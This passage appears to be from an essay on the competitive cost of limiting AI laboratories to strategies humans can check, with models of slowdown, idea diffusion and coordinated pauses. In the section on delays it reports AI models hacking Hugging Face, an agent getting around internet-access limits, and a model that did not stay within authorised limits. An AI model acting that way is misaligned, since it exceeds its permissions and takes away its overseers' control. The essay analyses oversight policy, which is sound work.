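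Better research may not always reduce the disadvantage of restricting AI to checkable strategies. Carlsmith separates what civilisation can improve from the features of the problem that nature sets, and he puts the loss of competitiveness from keeping AI reasoning readable in the second group. If the best strategies don't fit into reasoning that people can follow, six months of hard work on oversight might lower τ very little. The laboratory would then have to choose between keeping the restriction permanently and having no restriction at all.

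The pressure to lift a restriction also grows as the restriction slows research more. In the example where τ rises by 0.05 a month, the leader is under the most pressure in the ninth month, when checking cuts its speed by two thirds. If τ has risen because the systems have become hard to check, that may be the most dangerous time to lift the restriction. A laboratory that plans a temporary restriction would do better to decide when to end it based on evidence that checking works than on a date or the size of its lead.

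### What narrows the gap?

Both laboratories may be limited by the same shortage of computing power. Many improvements to algorithms help only at a large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. If both laboratories have T = 10, and the unrestricted one has reached A = 20 while the restricted one has reached A = 16, both have a capability of 100, and the unrestricted laboratory's better algorithms give it no advantage until it has enough chips to raise T above 16.

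Ideas also spread between laboratories. If a rival's methods became known after six months, a restricted laboratory that could adopt them immediately would never be more than about six months behind. With a fixed budget and τ = 0.2, the restricted laboratory would take 30 months to fall that far behind, and the gap would then stop growing. The spread of ideas hurts a restricted leader, because its followers can adopt its methods too.

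Companies do try to keep their methods secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He assumes that other companies could use the information.

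A restricted laboratory can adopt a rival's idea only if it can check it, and the ideas it missed because of the restriction are the ones that were hard to check. If a rival has used a strange new training method for a year without trouble, those results give a checker new evidence, although a method designed to fail later would also pass this test. Wider sharing could also speed up the whole field. In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, improvements shared across organisations can make progress self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

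Unchecked work also causes delays. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It stopped more training in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

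These delays were fairly short. At τ = 0.2, a laboratory loses about ten weeks of research a year. A rival would have to stop all its research for two weeks about five times a year to lose as much, and OpenAI's first pause covered only part of its training. A model that a company has trained but can't release may be a larger loss, because the company has already spent most of the money. It is also unclear how much of this trouble a restriction to checkable strategies would have prevented. Checking would help much more if it prevented an accident that closed a company or led a government to halt the work.

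### When everyone slows down

If every laboratory accepts the same restriction, none of them falls behind the others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a shared slowdown on 12 September 2026 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes his appeal to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures can catch up. Asking companies to slow down isn't the same as asking them to use only strategies that people can check, but both affect competition in the same way.

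According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. Ghaffary reports that Amodei also wanted government regulation, while Huang and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Trump, Ghaffary reports, dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". If only some companies slow down, they are not at a disadvantage to each other, but they still are to everyone else, including companies in other countries.

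A restriction shared by every company still delays progress by the same amount. With fixed budgets and τ = 0.2, progress that would have taken five years takes six years and three months. Someone with a disease that AI would have helped to cure after five years waits another 15 months. The dangers also arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time. A slowdown without checking would give them the same extra time, but it wouldn't stop a laboratory from using a strategy that nobody understood. Public opposition already slows the industry without adding such checks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

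Each member of an agreement would gain by secretly breaking it. At τ = 0.2, a laboratory that stopped checking would pull ahead of the others by 0.2 months every month. If inspectors noticed after three months, it would have gained about 18 days, which may not be worth the scandal. At τ = 0.66, it would have gained about two months in the same time. An agreement is therefore hardest to keep when checking slows research most, and inspectors would have to detect violations sooner as τ rose.

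Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. McCandlish said that METR's investigation was separate from this commitment but showed why evaluators were a good idea. The investigation also showed how slow and incomplete outside inspection can be. METR's researchers needed 11 weeks, even with access they called unprecedented, and they couldn't publish most of their best evidence.

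Their report can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's essay, because less than seven weeks of the investigation came after it. During those weeks, the company was preparing a public share sale that NDTV says could be the largest ever. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.
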